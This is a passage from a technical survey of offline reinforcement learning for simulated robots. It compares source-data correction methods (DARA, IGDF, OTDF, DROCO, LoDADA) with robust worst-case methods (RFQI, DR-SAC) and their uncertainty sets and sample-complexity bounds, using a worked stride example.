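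### What these methods optimize

The experiments in these papers measure success in the target environment as it was when its data were recorded. DARA's comparisons vary the amount of target data and the treatment of source data. DARA also ran its map policies in the source environment, but that was not new either, because the training data included recordings from it. The main experiments of BOSA, OTDF, DVDF and V2A report scores in the unchanged target. The OTDF, DVDF and V2A comparisons also test IGDF there, but the later DROCO paper ran IGDF on altered robots and found that its performance dropped.

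TABB's "robustness analysis" tests tolerance of a wider gap between source and target. Liu and Long multiply friction by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5, and each friction level defines a new target with its own training data. No TABB experiment changes the robot after training. Lyu and colleagues motivate OTDF with a humanoid robot whose parts degrade, so that old recordings no longer match it. The old recordings are the source and the worn robot is the target, and OTDF needs fresh data from the worn robot before it can adapt.

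All of these methods aim to maximize the expected return under the target dynamics. If the correction were perfect, the learner would perform the ordinary Bellman update with $P_{\text{tar}}$. That update does not depend on the dynamics after wear, so the robot in the stride example would still use the long stride.

The penalties do not account for wear. With $\eta$ above about 13.4, DARA's correction would push the source estimate of the long stride below 7, so DARA would choose the short stride, which happens to be the right choice for a worn robot. But the penalty depends only on the difference between source and target. If the two matched exactly, $\Delta r$ would be zero and DARA would choose the long stride at any $\eta$, although wear would still cut its value from 8 to 5.

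## Testing source-corrected policies on altered robots

The stride example uses invented numbers to show that a policy can be right for the target and still perform worse when the robot wears out. Qiao and colleagues measured this drop in performance on a simulated robot in the paper that introduces DROCO. They trained policies with IGDF, then tested them after changing the robot's joints or limbs.

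### The Hopper experiment

The target was the standard Hopper, and the target data were D4RL's expert recordings. The source was their joint-restricted Hopper, whose thigh joint is almost locked and whose foot joint turns only 18 degrees either way. They trained an expert controller for this robot and recorded a million transitions. They then used IGDF, which favours source transitions that fit the target's dynamics, to train policies on both datasets for a million steps. One policy was trained with all the target data, and another with a tenth of it and the same source data.

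The alterations at test time follow the levels that Lyu and colleagues defined in ODRL. For Hopper, the benchmark offers two joint restrictions and two changes of shape:

| Change to Hopper | Standard | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot joint, range in degrees | −45 to 45 | −36 to 36 | −22.5 to 22.5 | −9 to 9 |
| Leg joint, range in degrees | −150 to 0 | −120 to 0 | −75 to 0 | −30 to 0 |
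| Foot size | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Torso size | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Qiao and colleagues give the level of each alteration, but not which joint or body part they changed.

With all the target data, the policy lost 40.9% of its clean score under the medium joint restriction and 72.4% under the hard one. With a tenth of the data, the losses were larger at every level. Changes of shape showed the same pattern: at the easy level, the policy with less data lost 66.9% and the one with all the data lost 21.8%. A third test left the body alone and displaced the robot after each step. If the true next state was $s'$, the robot was instead in

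$$\bar s=\arg\min_{\bar s\in U_\epsilon(s')}Q\big(\bar s,\pi(\bar s)\big)$$

where $U_\epsilon(s')$ contains the states within a distance $\epsilon$ of $s'$. This "min-Q" perturbation therefore picks the nearby state with the lowest estimated value. The policy with less data was weaker here too.

The percentages are relative losses, so the clean scores are needed to tell how well the policies hopped. In the paper's main results, IGDF had a clean score of 70.1 with this source dataset and a tenth of the target data, so a 66.9% loss would leave about 23 points.

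Some of the loss may also be unavoidable. A Hopper whose leg joint bends 30 degrees instead of 150 might hop badly under any controller. Lyu and colleagues supply an expert's return as a reference for every altered robot. Comparing the policies with it would show how much of the 72.4% loss a better policy could recover, but Qiao and colleagues don't report that comparison. The problem affects their comparison between data sizes less, because both policies controlled the same altered robots.

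The source data contained a million transitions from a Hopper whose foot joint was more restricted than at the medium level. If the medium test restricted the foot, those transitions did not prevent a large drop in performance. One possible reason is that IGDF's filter favors source transitions that could have come from the standard robot, which are the least informative about a restricted joint. But the source robot's thigh was also almost locked, so its way of hopping may have been useless to a robot with a free thigh. Testing plain IQL on the merged data under the same perturbations would show whether the filter matters.

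### Why less data might make a policy fragile

Qiao and colleagues blame the policy's overfitting to the dynamics observed in the dataset. These dynamics differ from the true ones, and the difference grows as the dataset shrinks.

When outcomes depend on chance, a smaller dataset gives noisier estimates. If the long stride succeeds with probability 0.8, an estimate from 1,000 recorded strides has a standard error of about 0.013, and one from 100 strides has a standard error of 0.04. But MuJoCo is essentially deterministic, so a single recording is enough to show what follows from that state and action. A smaller dataset can cause errors only between recordings, where the networks have to interpolate. They can still overfit there, since a dataset one tenth the size repeats each target transition ten times as often if training draws the same number of them at each step.

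A rival explanation is that less data covers fewer states. A Hopper with a stiff foot lands in a slightly unusual posture and drifts away from the recorded states. With fewer recordings, it sooner reaches states where the policy has little data to support its choice of action. Expert data should make this worse, since an expert repeats nearly the same hop and rarely has to recover from a stumble.

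Qiao and colleagues say only that they sampled 10% of the data, but the loss of coverage depends on how they drew the sample. If they drew single transitions at random, the smaller dataset spans roughly the same region with wider gaps. The typical distance to the nearest recorded state then grows by a factor of $10^{1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the states vary. This factor is about 2.2 for three dimensions and 1.2 for all 11 dimensions of Hopper's state, which seems modest next to a threefold difference in degradation. Drawing whole episodes could reduce coverage more, because the sample might miss every example of some rare recovery.

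IGDF's filter complicates both explanations. It uses target transitions to learn which next states fit the target dynamics, so with less target data it may also have selected worse source data.

A simulator could separate the effect of unfamiliar states from that of unfamiliar dynamics, because it can place a robot in any state:

- Record the states that the altered Hopper reaches under the small-data policy, place the standard Hopper in them, and run the same policy. The dynamics are now those of the target data and only the states are unfamiliar, so failure here would point to coverage.
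- Place the altered Hopper in recorded states that its joints still allow, and watch the first few steps. The states are now familiar and only the dynamics have changed, so failure here would point to overfitting to the recorded dynamics.

Running both tests with both policies would show which kind of failure grows as the data shrink. The closest published result is the min-Q test, which moves the robot to unfamiliar states without altering its body. The small-data policy is weak under this test, which fits the coverage explanation. But displacing the next state also changes the dynamics, so the overfitting explanation predicts the same result.

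### How far the result generalises

The Hopper experiment used one algorithm, one robot and expert data. In an appendix, Qiao and colleagues report training IGDF, OTDF and DROCO with 100%, 50% and 10% of the target data on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. All three algorithms became more robust to min-Q perturbations as the target data increased, so the link between data size and fragility is not limited to IGDF or Hopper. On HalfCheetah, with 10% of the target data, IGDF and OTDF each lost over half their score under an easy joint restriction.

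The wider evidence is still limited because it again comes from expert data, and the tests that vary the amount of data under altered joints or limbs involve only Hopper. A tenth of a D4RL expert dataset is about 100,000 transitions, 20 times what ODRL provides for a walking robot, so the experiments provide little evidence about policies trained on a few thousand transitions.

Qiao and colleagues conclude that policies trained on source and target data together can be highly sensitive to changes after training, especially when target data are scarce. Their results support this, but they include no policy trained on the target data alone, which might be just as fragile or more so. The experiments therefore show that correcting source data doesn't protect a policy against later changes, but leave open whether using source data makes it more fragile.

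### ODRL and its failures on mazes and hands

In ODRL, Lyu and colleagues test policies only on the altered robot, which also supplies some of the training data. They don't change the robot further after training.

The benchmark has 122 tasks in three families:

| Family | Tasks | What changes in the target | Offline target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | 80 | Friction, gravity, joint ranges or body shape | 5,000 transitions |
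| AntMaze | 18 | Walls of the maze, with six layouts in each of three sizes | 10,000 transitions |
| Adroit hand | 24 | Joint ranges of the thumb and index finger, or length of the other fingers and the index finger | 5,000 transitions |

In AntMaze, the four-legged Ant walks through a maze and receives a reward of 1 only when it reaches the goal. Its body, starting point and goal stay the same, so it adapts by finding a new route. Adroit is a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom that twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. The difficulty labels aren't comparable between families. An easy joint restriction leaves most walking robots 80% of the joint's range but the hand only half. The medium and hard levels leave the hand a quarter and an eighth.

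Each of the two systems can be online, meaning that the learner can act in it, or offline, which gives four settings. Lyu and colleagues found that no algorithm was best in every case. Simply merging the data sometimes beat methods designed for mismatched dynamics, and better source data did not reliably help. A larger change did not always make learning harder. For example, almost all methods did well on an Ant with the hard ankle restriction. At least for that robot, the learner could handle a severe restriction once it had data from the restricted body. Qiao and colleagues' policies had no such data for the bodies they were tested on.

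On the mazes, no algorithm achieved a meaningful return when the source and target were both online, and most scored 0 with an online source and offline target data. On the hand, only two algorithms did comparatively well when both were online: DARC, the online forerunner of DARA, and an algorithm that used DARC's classifiers to weight source transitions instead of changing their rewards. When the source data were expert recordings and the target was online, only RLPD did consistently well. RLPD does not correct for dynamics but stabilises learning with an ensemble of value networks and layer normalization, which suggests that unstable value estimates were a large part of the problem.

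These failures all occurred with at least one system online. The fully offline tests covered just four tasks, Ant at two friction levels and Walker2d with two restrictions on the foot joint. Plain IQL and TD3_BC, which adds imitation to an ordinary online algorithm, beat BOSA and DARA on some of them. ODRL's results therefore don't show how offline methods would do on the mazes and hands. Qiao and colleagues nevertheless cite the failures as a reason to test DROCO only on walking robots. They add that DROCO, BOSA, DARA, IGDF and OTDF struggled on AntMaze and Adroit in their own trials, but give no scores.

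### Later offline results

Xia, Yang and Xu (2026) ran the missing offline tests in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, LoDADA, groups the target's next states into clusters, assigns each source transition to the nearest cluster and drops those that lie too far away. In each cluster, it then trains a classifier to tell source state-action pairs from target ones. If the classifier separates them easily, the two systems are reaching similar next states from different states and actions, which suggests that their dynamics differ there. LoDADA keeps 90%, 80% or 70% of a cluster's source transitions, depending on whether the estimated difference is low, medium or high. It trains the policy with IQL and, like OTDF, keeps it close to the behaviour in the target data.

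LoDADA had the highest total score on the six medium-sized mazes with each of two D4RL source datasets. Xia and colleagues credit its local filter, which can keep source transitions that fit the new layout. Stricter filtering did worse because it removed more data, and the remaining data covered fewer states.

Offline learners may also have an advantage on these mazes, because they can start with recordings of successful trips instead of having to find the goal themselves. Lyu and colleagues report that the online algorithm soft actor-critic never reached the goal in the altered mazes, even after five million steps, so they had to collect the target data with a goal-reaching policy guided by waypoints. This doesn't explain why Qiao and colleagues' offline trials went badly, and without their scores or maze sizes the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

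On the hand's pen and door tasks at the medium and hard levels, LoDADA again had the highest total of the seven methods Xia and colleagues compared.

ODRL's finding that no method is best in every setting still holds. LoDADA averaged 37.7 over 32 walking tasks with altered gravity or friction, compared with 32.7 for DmC, which generates extra training data with a diffusion model, and 28.0 for plain IQL. LoDADA scored highest on 18 of the 32 tasks, but on Walker2d with doubled friction it scored 62.0 and plain IQL scored 72.9. On Hopper with five times the normal friction, every method scored about 8 or less.

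These are all clean scores, measured on targets that supplied some of the training data. Xia and colleagues also varied the amount of target data. LoDADA's clean score on walking robots stayed fairly stable until they had removed about half of that data, and the drop became more noticeable when only 10–20% remained. They did not test those policies on further altered robots, so a policy trained on half the data could have kept its clean score and still become more fragile.

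## Robust fitted Q-iteration: planning for the worst case from one dataset

Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI) deals only with changes that may happen after the data is recorded, whereas correcting source data prepares a policy for the target as it was during recording. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022) assume that all the data comes from one system, with no source domain. They look for the policy with the best worst-case return over an uncertainty set around that system's dynamics.

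The recordings come from only one member of that set, the nominal dynamics. RFQI handles this with a dual formula, which replaces the robust Bellman operator's search over dynamics with a search for a single number.

### The total-variation dual

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With radius $\sigma$, the worst case can therefore shift a share $\sigma$ of the probability from some next states to others. The most harmful shift takes it from the best next states and gives it to the worst state there is. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, write the result as

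$$\inf_{q:\,\text{TV}(q,P)\le\sigma}\mathbb{E}_q[V]=\max_{0\le\tau\le B}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\min(V,\tau)\big]-\sigma\big(\tau-\min V\big)\Big\}$$

where $P$ is the nominal distribution of next states, $V$ is their value and $B$ is the largest possible value. The formula treats every outcome worth more than $\tau$ as if it were worth $\tau$, then moves a share $\sigma$ from there to the worst state. The only expectation on the right is under $P$, so recordings from the nominal system are enough to estimate it.

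In the stride example, the expression in braces for the long stride is $(0.8-\sigma)\tau$. It is largest at $\tau=10$, which gives the robust value of $10(0.8-\sigma)$ found earlier. With $\sigma=0.3$ the long stride is worth 5, so the planner chooses the short stride, which earns a certain 7. With $\sigma=0.05$ the long stride is worth 7.5, so the planner chooses it. The worn robot lies outside the smaller set given by $\sigma=0.05$, so the guarantee of at least 7.5 doesn't cover it, and the policy earns 5 there.

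The term $\min V$ is hard to compute for a robot because nobody can search all possible states for the worst one. Panaganti and colleagues therefore assume a fail state that gives no reward and that the robot can never leave under any dynamics in the set. If rewards are never negative, $\min V$ is then 0. Their example is a robot that has collapsed and cannot get up. The assumption suits Hopper better than HalfCheetah, because HalfCheetah's reward can be negative and its episodes continue in the standard simulator after it topples.

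### The algorithm

Finding the best $\tau$ separately for every state and action would be hopeless in a continuous space. RFQI trains one function $g(s,a)$ to supply it everywhere. The steps, with the formulas slightly rearranged, are:

1. Start with $Q=0$.
2. Compute $V(s')=\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ for the recorded next states, and train $g$ to maximise the average of $\min(V(s'),g(s,a))-\sigma g(s,a)$ over the dataset.
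3. Fit a new $Q$ by least squares to the targets $r+\gamma\big[\min(V(s'),g(s,a))-\sigma g(s,a)\big]$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then choose the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

When $\sigma=0$ and $g$ is large enough, the target in step 3 is the ordinary Bellman target, so the algorithm becomes fitted Q-iteration (FQI), the non-robust method that RFQI extends.

For the long stride with $\sigma=0.3$, the best $g$ is 10, so each recorded success contributes $10-3=7$ and each fall contributes $0-3=-3$. No single recording shows the worst case, but the least-squares fit averages these contributions to the worst-case value, $0.8\times7-0.2\times3=5$.

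Because the dual takes a maximum over $\tau$, a wrong value of $g$ can only make the estimate more pessimistic, provided that the averages are exact. With $g=5$, for example, the long stride would be worth 2.5. But if $g$ is flexible enough to fit each recording separately, at 10 for every success and 0 for every fall, the average is 5.6, which is too high. This could happen with robot data, where the same state and action hardly ever occur twice.

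The practical version of RFQI builds on BCQ. A generative network proposes actions similar to the recorded ones, and step 2 takes the maximum over those proposals. RFQI thus keeps BCQ's protection against unfamiliar actions and adds a worst case over next states.

### What the guarantee assumes

Besides the fail state, the proof needs three assumptions:

- Coverage. For every possible policy, take the frequency with which it would visit a state and action in the nominal system, and divide by their frequency in the data. This ratio never exceeds $\sqrt{C}$.
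- Approximate completeness. Applying the robust Bellman operator to any function in the chosen class $\mathcal{F}$ gives something that another member of $\mathcal{F}$ matches with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon_c$.
- Dual realizability. The class $\mathcal{G}$ that supplies $g$ contains a function within $\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$ of the best possible one, as measured by the loss in step 2.

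Suppose that RFQI runs for $K$ rounds on $N$ transitions, and write $H$ for $1/(1-\gamma)$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the worst-case return of the learned policy falls short of the best achievable by at most

$$\frac{16H^3}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\,L}{N}}+H^2\Big[\gamma^K+\sqrt{C}\,\big(\gamma\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}+\sqrt{6\varepsilon_c}\big)\Big],\qquad L=\log\frac{2|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{G}|}{\delta}$$

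The first term comes from finite data. In the brackets, $\gamma^K$ comes from stopping after $K$ rounds, and the rest comes from the limits of the function classes.

The coverage assumption concerns only the nominal system, so the data need not include anything from an altered robot. This is enough partly because of the fail state, whose value is known to be 0. In the worst case, the shifted probability goes to that state, and any unfamiliar posture a worn robot might reach is worth at least as much. The assumption is still demanding because it must hold for every policy, including bad ones, so a dataset of near-identical expert hops does not satisfy it.

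The theorem's bound is also too loose to be useful for a dataset the size of D4RL's. When rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, no return can exceed 100. With $\sigma=0.5$, perfect coverage ($C=1$) and a logarithm $L$ of only 10, which is optimistic for neural networks, the bound's first term is still about 430,000 after a million transitions. Reducing it to 100 takes about $2\times10^{13}$ transitions. The theorem does establish that the error from finite data vanishes as the dataset grows.

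### Perturbation tests

Panaganti and colleagues trained RFQI and FQI on the same data and then changed the simulator. The returns below are raw episode totals, not normalized scores.

| Robot and training data | Change after training | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, their own dataset | Foot-joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | about 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, D4RL medium | Joint damping changed by 30% | about 1,400 | 3,000 |
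| HalfCheetah, D4RL medium | Joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | about 5,500 |

RFQI's return on Hopper with altered damping was 3,000, almost the same as on the unaltered Hopper. In Cartpole, where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, RFQI's return was 75% higher than FQI's when each action had a 40% chance of being random. It did about as well there as a "soft-robust" online algorithm that trained on data from several versions of the system.

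The two algorithms performed similarly under other changes, including those to Hopper's motor range or thigh stiffness and to HalfCheetah's joint damping or friction. Changes in damping therefore led to a difference between them on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah. Panaganti and colleagues suggest that the data may not be representative for some parameters, which would make changes in those parameters hard for any offline method to handle.

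They tried five radius values from 0.2 to 0.6 and chose 0.5 for Cartpole and Hopper and 0.3 for HalfCheetah. FQI has no radius to tune, so RFQI had more chances to do well. If they chose the radius using returns from altered robots, they also used information that someone with only a fixed dataset would lack.

### Kullback-Leibler and chi-square sets

Total variation is one of several ways to measure the size of a change. Two common alternatives depend on the ratio between the new and the nominal probability of each outcome:

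$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\frac{q}{P}\Big],\qquad \chi^2(q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\Big(\frac{q}{P}-1\Big)^2\Big]$$

Huang and colleagues give exact duals for both (and for Wasserstein sets, which matter for DROCO). For the Kullback-Leibler (KL) set,

$$\inf_{q:\,\text{KL}(q\|P)\le\sigma}\mathbb{E}_q[V]=\max_{0\le\eta\le B/\sigma}\Big\{-\eta\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-V/\eta}\big]-\eta\sigma\Big\}$$

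where the expression at $\eta=0$ means the lowest value that has positive probability under $P$. For the chi-square set,

$$\inf_{q:\,\chi^2(q\|P)\le\sigma}\mathbb{E}_q[V]=\max_{0\le\tau\le 2B(1+\sigma)/\sigma}\Big\{\tau-\sqrt{(1+\sigma)\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\tau-V)_+^2\big]}\Big\}$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise.

In the KL case, the worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by a factor proportional to $e^{-V/\eta}$, which shifts probability from good outcomes to bad ones. When the radius $\sigma$ is moderate, the chi-square worst case is the mean value minus $\sqrt{\sigma}$ times the standard deviation. For the long stride, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 4, so a radius of 0.5625 gives $8-0.75\times4=5$.

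The same radius means very different things in the three sets:

| Set around the target dynamics | Radius above which the short stride is better | Radius that reaches the worn robot | Radius at which every long stride may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.028 | 0.223 | 1.61 |
| Chi-square | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 4 |

The choice of uncertainty set also matters when the data come from a source domain. The source robot never falls on its long stride, so its recordings contain no falls. KL and chi-square sets can only rescale probabilities that are already above zero, so they cannot add falls, and both duals return 10 at every radius. A total-variation set around the same data can move probability to a fall, and with radius 0.5 it gives the correct deployment value of 5.

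The same effect can occur by chance without any source domain. Ten long strides by the target robot contain no fall with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. A KL or chi-square set centred on ten such fall-free recordings would again give 10, however large its radius.

The problem is general in MuJoCo because a KL or chi-square set around deterministic dynamics contains only those dynamics. A learned model usually predicts a spread of next states that the worst case can reweight, but the protection then depends on how wide and realistic that spread is. Huang and colleagues avoid the issue when proving guarantees for their own algorithm by assuming that every next state has a positive probability density, which does not hold for deterministic robots.

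The KL dual also needs more than one next state for each state and action. With a single recorded $s'$, the expression in braces reduces to $V(s')-\eta\sigma$, whose maximum is $V(s')$, at $\eta=0$. If eight successes and two falls were handled one at a time, their targets would average 8, the same as with a radius of zero. The total-variation target avoids this problem because, once $g$ is fixed, it is an ordinary average over recordings.

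### Separate worst cases at every state and action

These duals solve the problem separately for each state and action. This is valid only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning an adversary could choose the dynamics for each state-action pair independently of the others.

A two-legged robot receives a reward of 10 if it completes a long stride on each leg in succession and 0 otherwise. Wear in one knee, nobody knows which, has cut the success rate on that side from 0.8 to 0.5. Whichever knee is worn, attempting both strides has an expected reward of $10\times0.8\times0.5=4$. The smallest rectangular set that contains both possible robots also contains one with two worn knees, for which the expected reward is $10\times0.5\times0.5=2.5$. If a safe alternative gives a reward of 3, a planner that uses the rectangular set chooses it and loses 1 in expected reward, because it plans for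 two worn knees when only one is worn.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) also describes a looser form, s-rectangularity, in which the set is a product over states only, so the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state can be linked. This would not help with the two knees if the strides begin in different states.

Conservatism also builds up over time, because the adversary gets a fresh allowance at every step. For a deterministic robot with a fail state, the total-variation dual can be solved by hand. The best cap is $\tau=V(s')$, and the robust Bellman target is

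$$r+\gamma(1-\sigma)V(s')$$

This is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the radius that Panaganti and colleagues used for Hopper, the effective discount factor is 0.495, and a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. This is equivalent to planning for a robot that has an even chance of collapsing permanently at each step, which bears little resemblance to a robot with a stiffer foot joint.

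RFQI's networks solve the dual only approximately, so the actual algorithm may behave differently, but the formula still suggests a control experiment. Panaganti and colleagues set $\gamma=0.99$ for both RFQI and FQI. Running FQI with a discount factor near 0.5 would show how much of RFQI's advantage comes from looking less far ahead.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, call rectangular sets potentially "overly conservative" in high-dimensional problems. Their method, RRPI, plans against a small collection of learned models instead of a ball around one model. This gives the adversary fewer options, but RRPI still picks the worst model afresh in each Bellman update, so the choices at different states remain separate.

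### How much data robust learning needs

The sharpest results concern small, finite problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions, in which the learner can draw equally many next states for every state and action. The question is how many samples it needs to find a policy whose worst-case value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ordinary learning, with no uncertainty set, needs

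$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

For total-variation sets, Chen and colleagues present upper and lower bounds that match at

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

So robust learning is never harder than ordinary learning here, and it becomes easier once $\sigma$ exceeds $1-\gamma$. Intuitively, an adversary that can end the episode with probability $\sigma$ at each step shortens the horizon, so errors about the distant future matter less. This does not mean that robust training produces a better robot from less data, because the policy only has to come close to a lower, worst-case value.

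KL and chi-square sets behave differently. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, prove new bounds for the KL case in terms of $p_{\min}$, the smallest nonzero probability of any next state. For radii below 1, it is enough to multiply the ordinary requirement by

$$1+\min\Big\{e^{\sigma/p_{\min}},\frac{\sqrt{\sigma}}{p_{\min}},\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\Big\}+\frac{\sqrt{\sigma}}{1-\gamma}$$

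For radii from $1-\gamma$ up to $\log(1/p_{\min})$, no method can manage with a multiple smaller than

$$\max\Big\{1,\frac{\sigma e^{\sigma}}{1-\gamma},\frac{\sigma^2(1-\gamma)}{p_{\min}}\Big\}$$

Both expressions can grow as $p_{\min}$ shrinks. A KL worst case puts extra weight on rare bad outcomes, whose probabilities are the hardest to estimate.

We compare the three sets on a task with $\gamma=0.99$ and $p_{\min}=0.2$, where each set has the radius needed to include the worn robot's dynamics from the stride example. The chi-square figures use earlier bounds that Wang and colleagues summarise.

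| Set | Radius | Samples needed, relative to ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.3 | about 1/30 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.223 | between 28 and 51 times |
| Chi-square | 0.5625 | between 57 and 76 times |

The table shows only how the data requirements scale, because the bounds omit constants and logarithms. Even so, protecting against the same physical change can take less data than ordinary learning or much more, depending on the shape of the uncertainty set.

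Once the KL radius $\sigma$ reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, which is 1.61 for the long stride, the adversary can make the worst possible outcome certain. Wang and colleagues prove that the learner then needs about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples for any accuracy $\varepsilon$, because it has to learn which outcomes are possible but not their probabilities. If a fall has a probability of one in a thousand, that is on the order of a thousand samples per state and action.

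The data requirement depends on the objective as well as the uncertainty set. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum, and proves a lower bound on the data needed. The bound has an additional term for robustness that increases with the set's radius, so robustness can require more data in this setting.

RFQI's own bound is much looser. Its sample requirement grows as $1/\sigma^2$ when the radius $\sigma$ shrinks, even though the problem at $\sigma=0$ is ordinary offline learning. Results for finite problems suggest that this growth comes from the proof method. More seriously, all the sharper bounds assume the same number of samples for every state and action, which offline datasets do not provide. The HYDRO method of Le Pham Van and colleagues adds a simulator to compensate for scarce data.

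### Estimation error and later change

Planning for the worst case can cover estimation error, since the learner knows the nominal dynamics only from limited data. It can also guard against a change in the dynamics after training, which would be a danger even if the learner knew the nominal dynamics perfectly. Huang and colleagues treat the radius as deliberate protection against such a change and account separately for the error in the learned model.

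The two purposes call for different radii. Suppose that 80% of the recorded long strides succeed, and that the planner allows for two standard errors:

| Recorded long strides | Two standard errors | Robust value of the long stride | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.16 | 6.4 | Short |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 7.92 | Long |

A radius for estimation error should shrink as data accumulate, but a radius for wear should stay at 0.3 however many strides the robot has recorded, because more data about a healthy robot do not reduce the wear on its parts. With total variation the two radii add, so a planner with 25 recordings would need a radius of 0.46 to cover both. KL radii cannot be added in this way because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality.

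RRPI guards against estimation error. Lin and colleagues train an ensemble of models on the same dataset, and each Bellman update uses the model that gives the lowest target. The models disagree more where data are thin, so the update lowers values there and stays close to the ordinary update where data are plentiful. With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible models, the whole ensemble would converge on the nominal dynamics, and RRPI would choose the long stride.

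The experiments match that purpose. RRPI averaged 89.1 over 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, which plans for a low percentile of the plausible models, and 73.7 for conservative Q-learning. When Lin and colleagues replaced the worst model with a randomly chosen one, the score fell on every dataset, by between 1.2% (HalfCheetah expert) and 71.9% (Hopper random). All these scores come from unaltered robots, so they cannot support Lin and colleagues' suggestion that the comparison with PMDB points to "better resilience under extreme transition perturbations".

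DR-SAC (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a robust version of soft actor-critic that uses a KL set with a fixed radius. To get several next states for each state and action, Cui and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a generative network, on the recorded transitions and sample from it. Like RFQI, DR-SAC learns one function that gives the dual variable $\eta$ for every state and action. To test protection against later change, they train DR-SAC offline on data from the nominal system and then alter the system's parameters, its sensor readings or its actions.

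When engine power was changed by 20% in LunarLander, a simulated landing craft, DR-SAC scored 240 and every other algorithm scored less than 180. On HalfCheetah, DR-SAC's return stayed above 6,300 when the damping of the back joints varied by up to 50%, while ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC) fell below 5,950. The headline figure, a reward 9.8 times SAC's when engine power dropped by 30%, is less informative because a ratio becomes large whenever the weaker score is close to zero.

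Cartpole offers the fairest comparison because Cui and colleagues first trained every algorithm to the maximum score of 500 in the unaltered system, so differences under perturbation don't reflect better scores in that system. With moderate sensor noise, DR-SAC did over 75% better than two non-robust algorithms, SAC and DDPG. Sensor noise doesn't change the dynamics, however. A second Cartpole test used random actions, which are closer to a change in dynamics, and DR-SAC outperformed RFQI there.

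The comparison with RFQI is flawed because Cui and colleagues searched for DR-SAC's best radius, 0.75 on Cartpole, and gave RFQI the same number. DR-SAC's radius measures KL divergence, while RFQI's measures total variation. In the stride example, a KL radius of 0.75 lowers the long stride's value from 8 to about 2.3, and a total-variation radius of 0.75 lowers it to 0.5. The original search for RFQI's radius went only up to 0.6. RFQI also did poorly on Pendulum and HalfCheetah before any perturbation, as did plain FQI. Cui and colleagues suggest that BCQ's restriction to familiar actions suited their datasets badly, because 30% to 50% of the recorded actions were random.

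DR-SAC's speed advantage is clearer. On LunarLander, DR-SAC trained in 36 minutes and RFQI in 238, mainly because RFQI takes 1,000 gradient steps to fit its dual function in each update, while DR-SAC takes five.

It is less clear why DR-SAC is robust on HalfCheetah and Pendulum. Both have essentially deterministic dynamics, so a KL set around the true dynamics would contain no alternatives and offer no protection. The worst case can only reweight the next states that the autoencoder generates, and their spread reflects the autoencoder's imprecision at least as much as the true dynamics. If DR-SAC is robust because of that spread, a more accurate autoencoder would make it less robust. Cui and colleagues found that changing the size of the autoencoder's latent code did not reduce robustness on Pendulum, but a direct test would vary the spread of the generated states while keeping the KL radius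 fixed.

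## MICRO: conservative Bellman targets and value penalties in a single domain

Most offline algorithms are pessimistic. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual principle as penalizing the estimated values of states and actions that the data cover poorly. This penalty protects against uncertainty about the system that produced the data. MICRO, a method from 2023, uses the same kind of penalty to try to protect against later changes to that system.

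### What conservative Q-learning and MOPO prove

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the ordinary squared error. It pushes down the values of actions that the current policy favours and pushes up those of recorded actions:

$$L_Q=\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

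Here $y$ is the Bellman target, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\mu$ approximates the current policy. In a table of values, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. An action that the policy chooses twice as often as the data did loses $\alpha$, and one that it chooses equally often loses nothing. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the penalty is $\alpha$ times the chi-square divergence between the policy and the behaviour policy. RFQI's uncertainty sets limit changes in next states, whereas this divergence concerns only actions.

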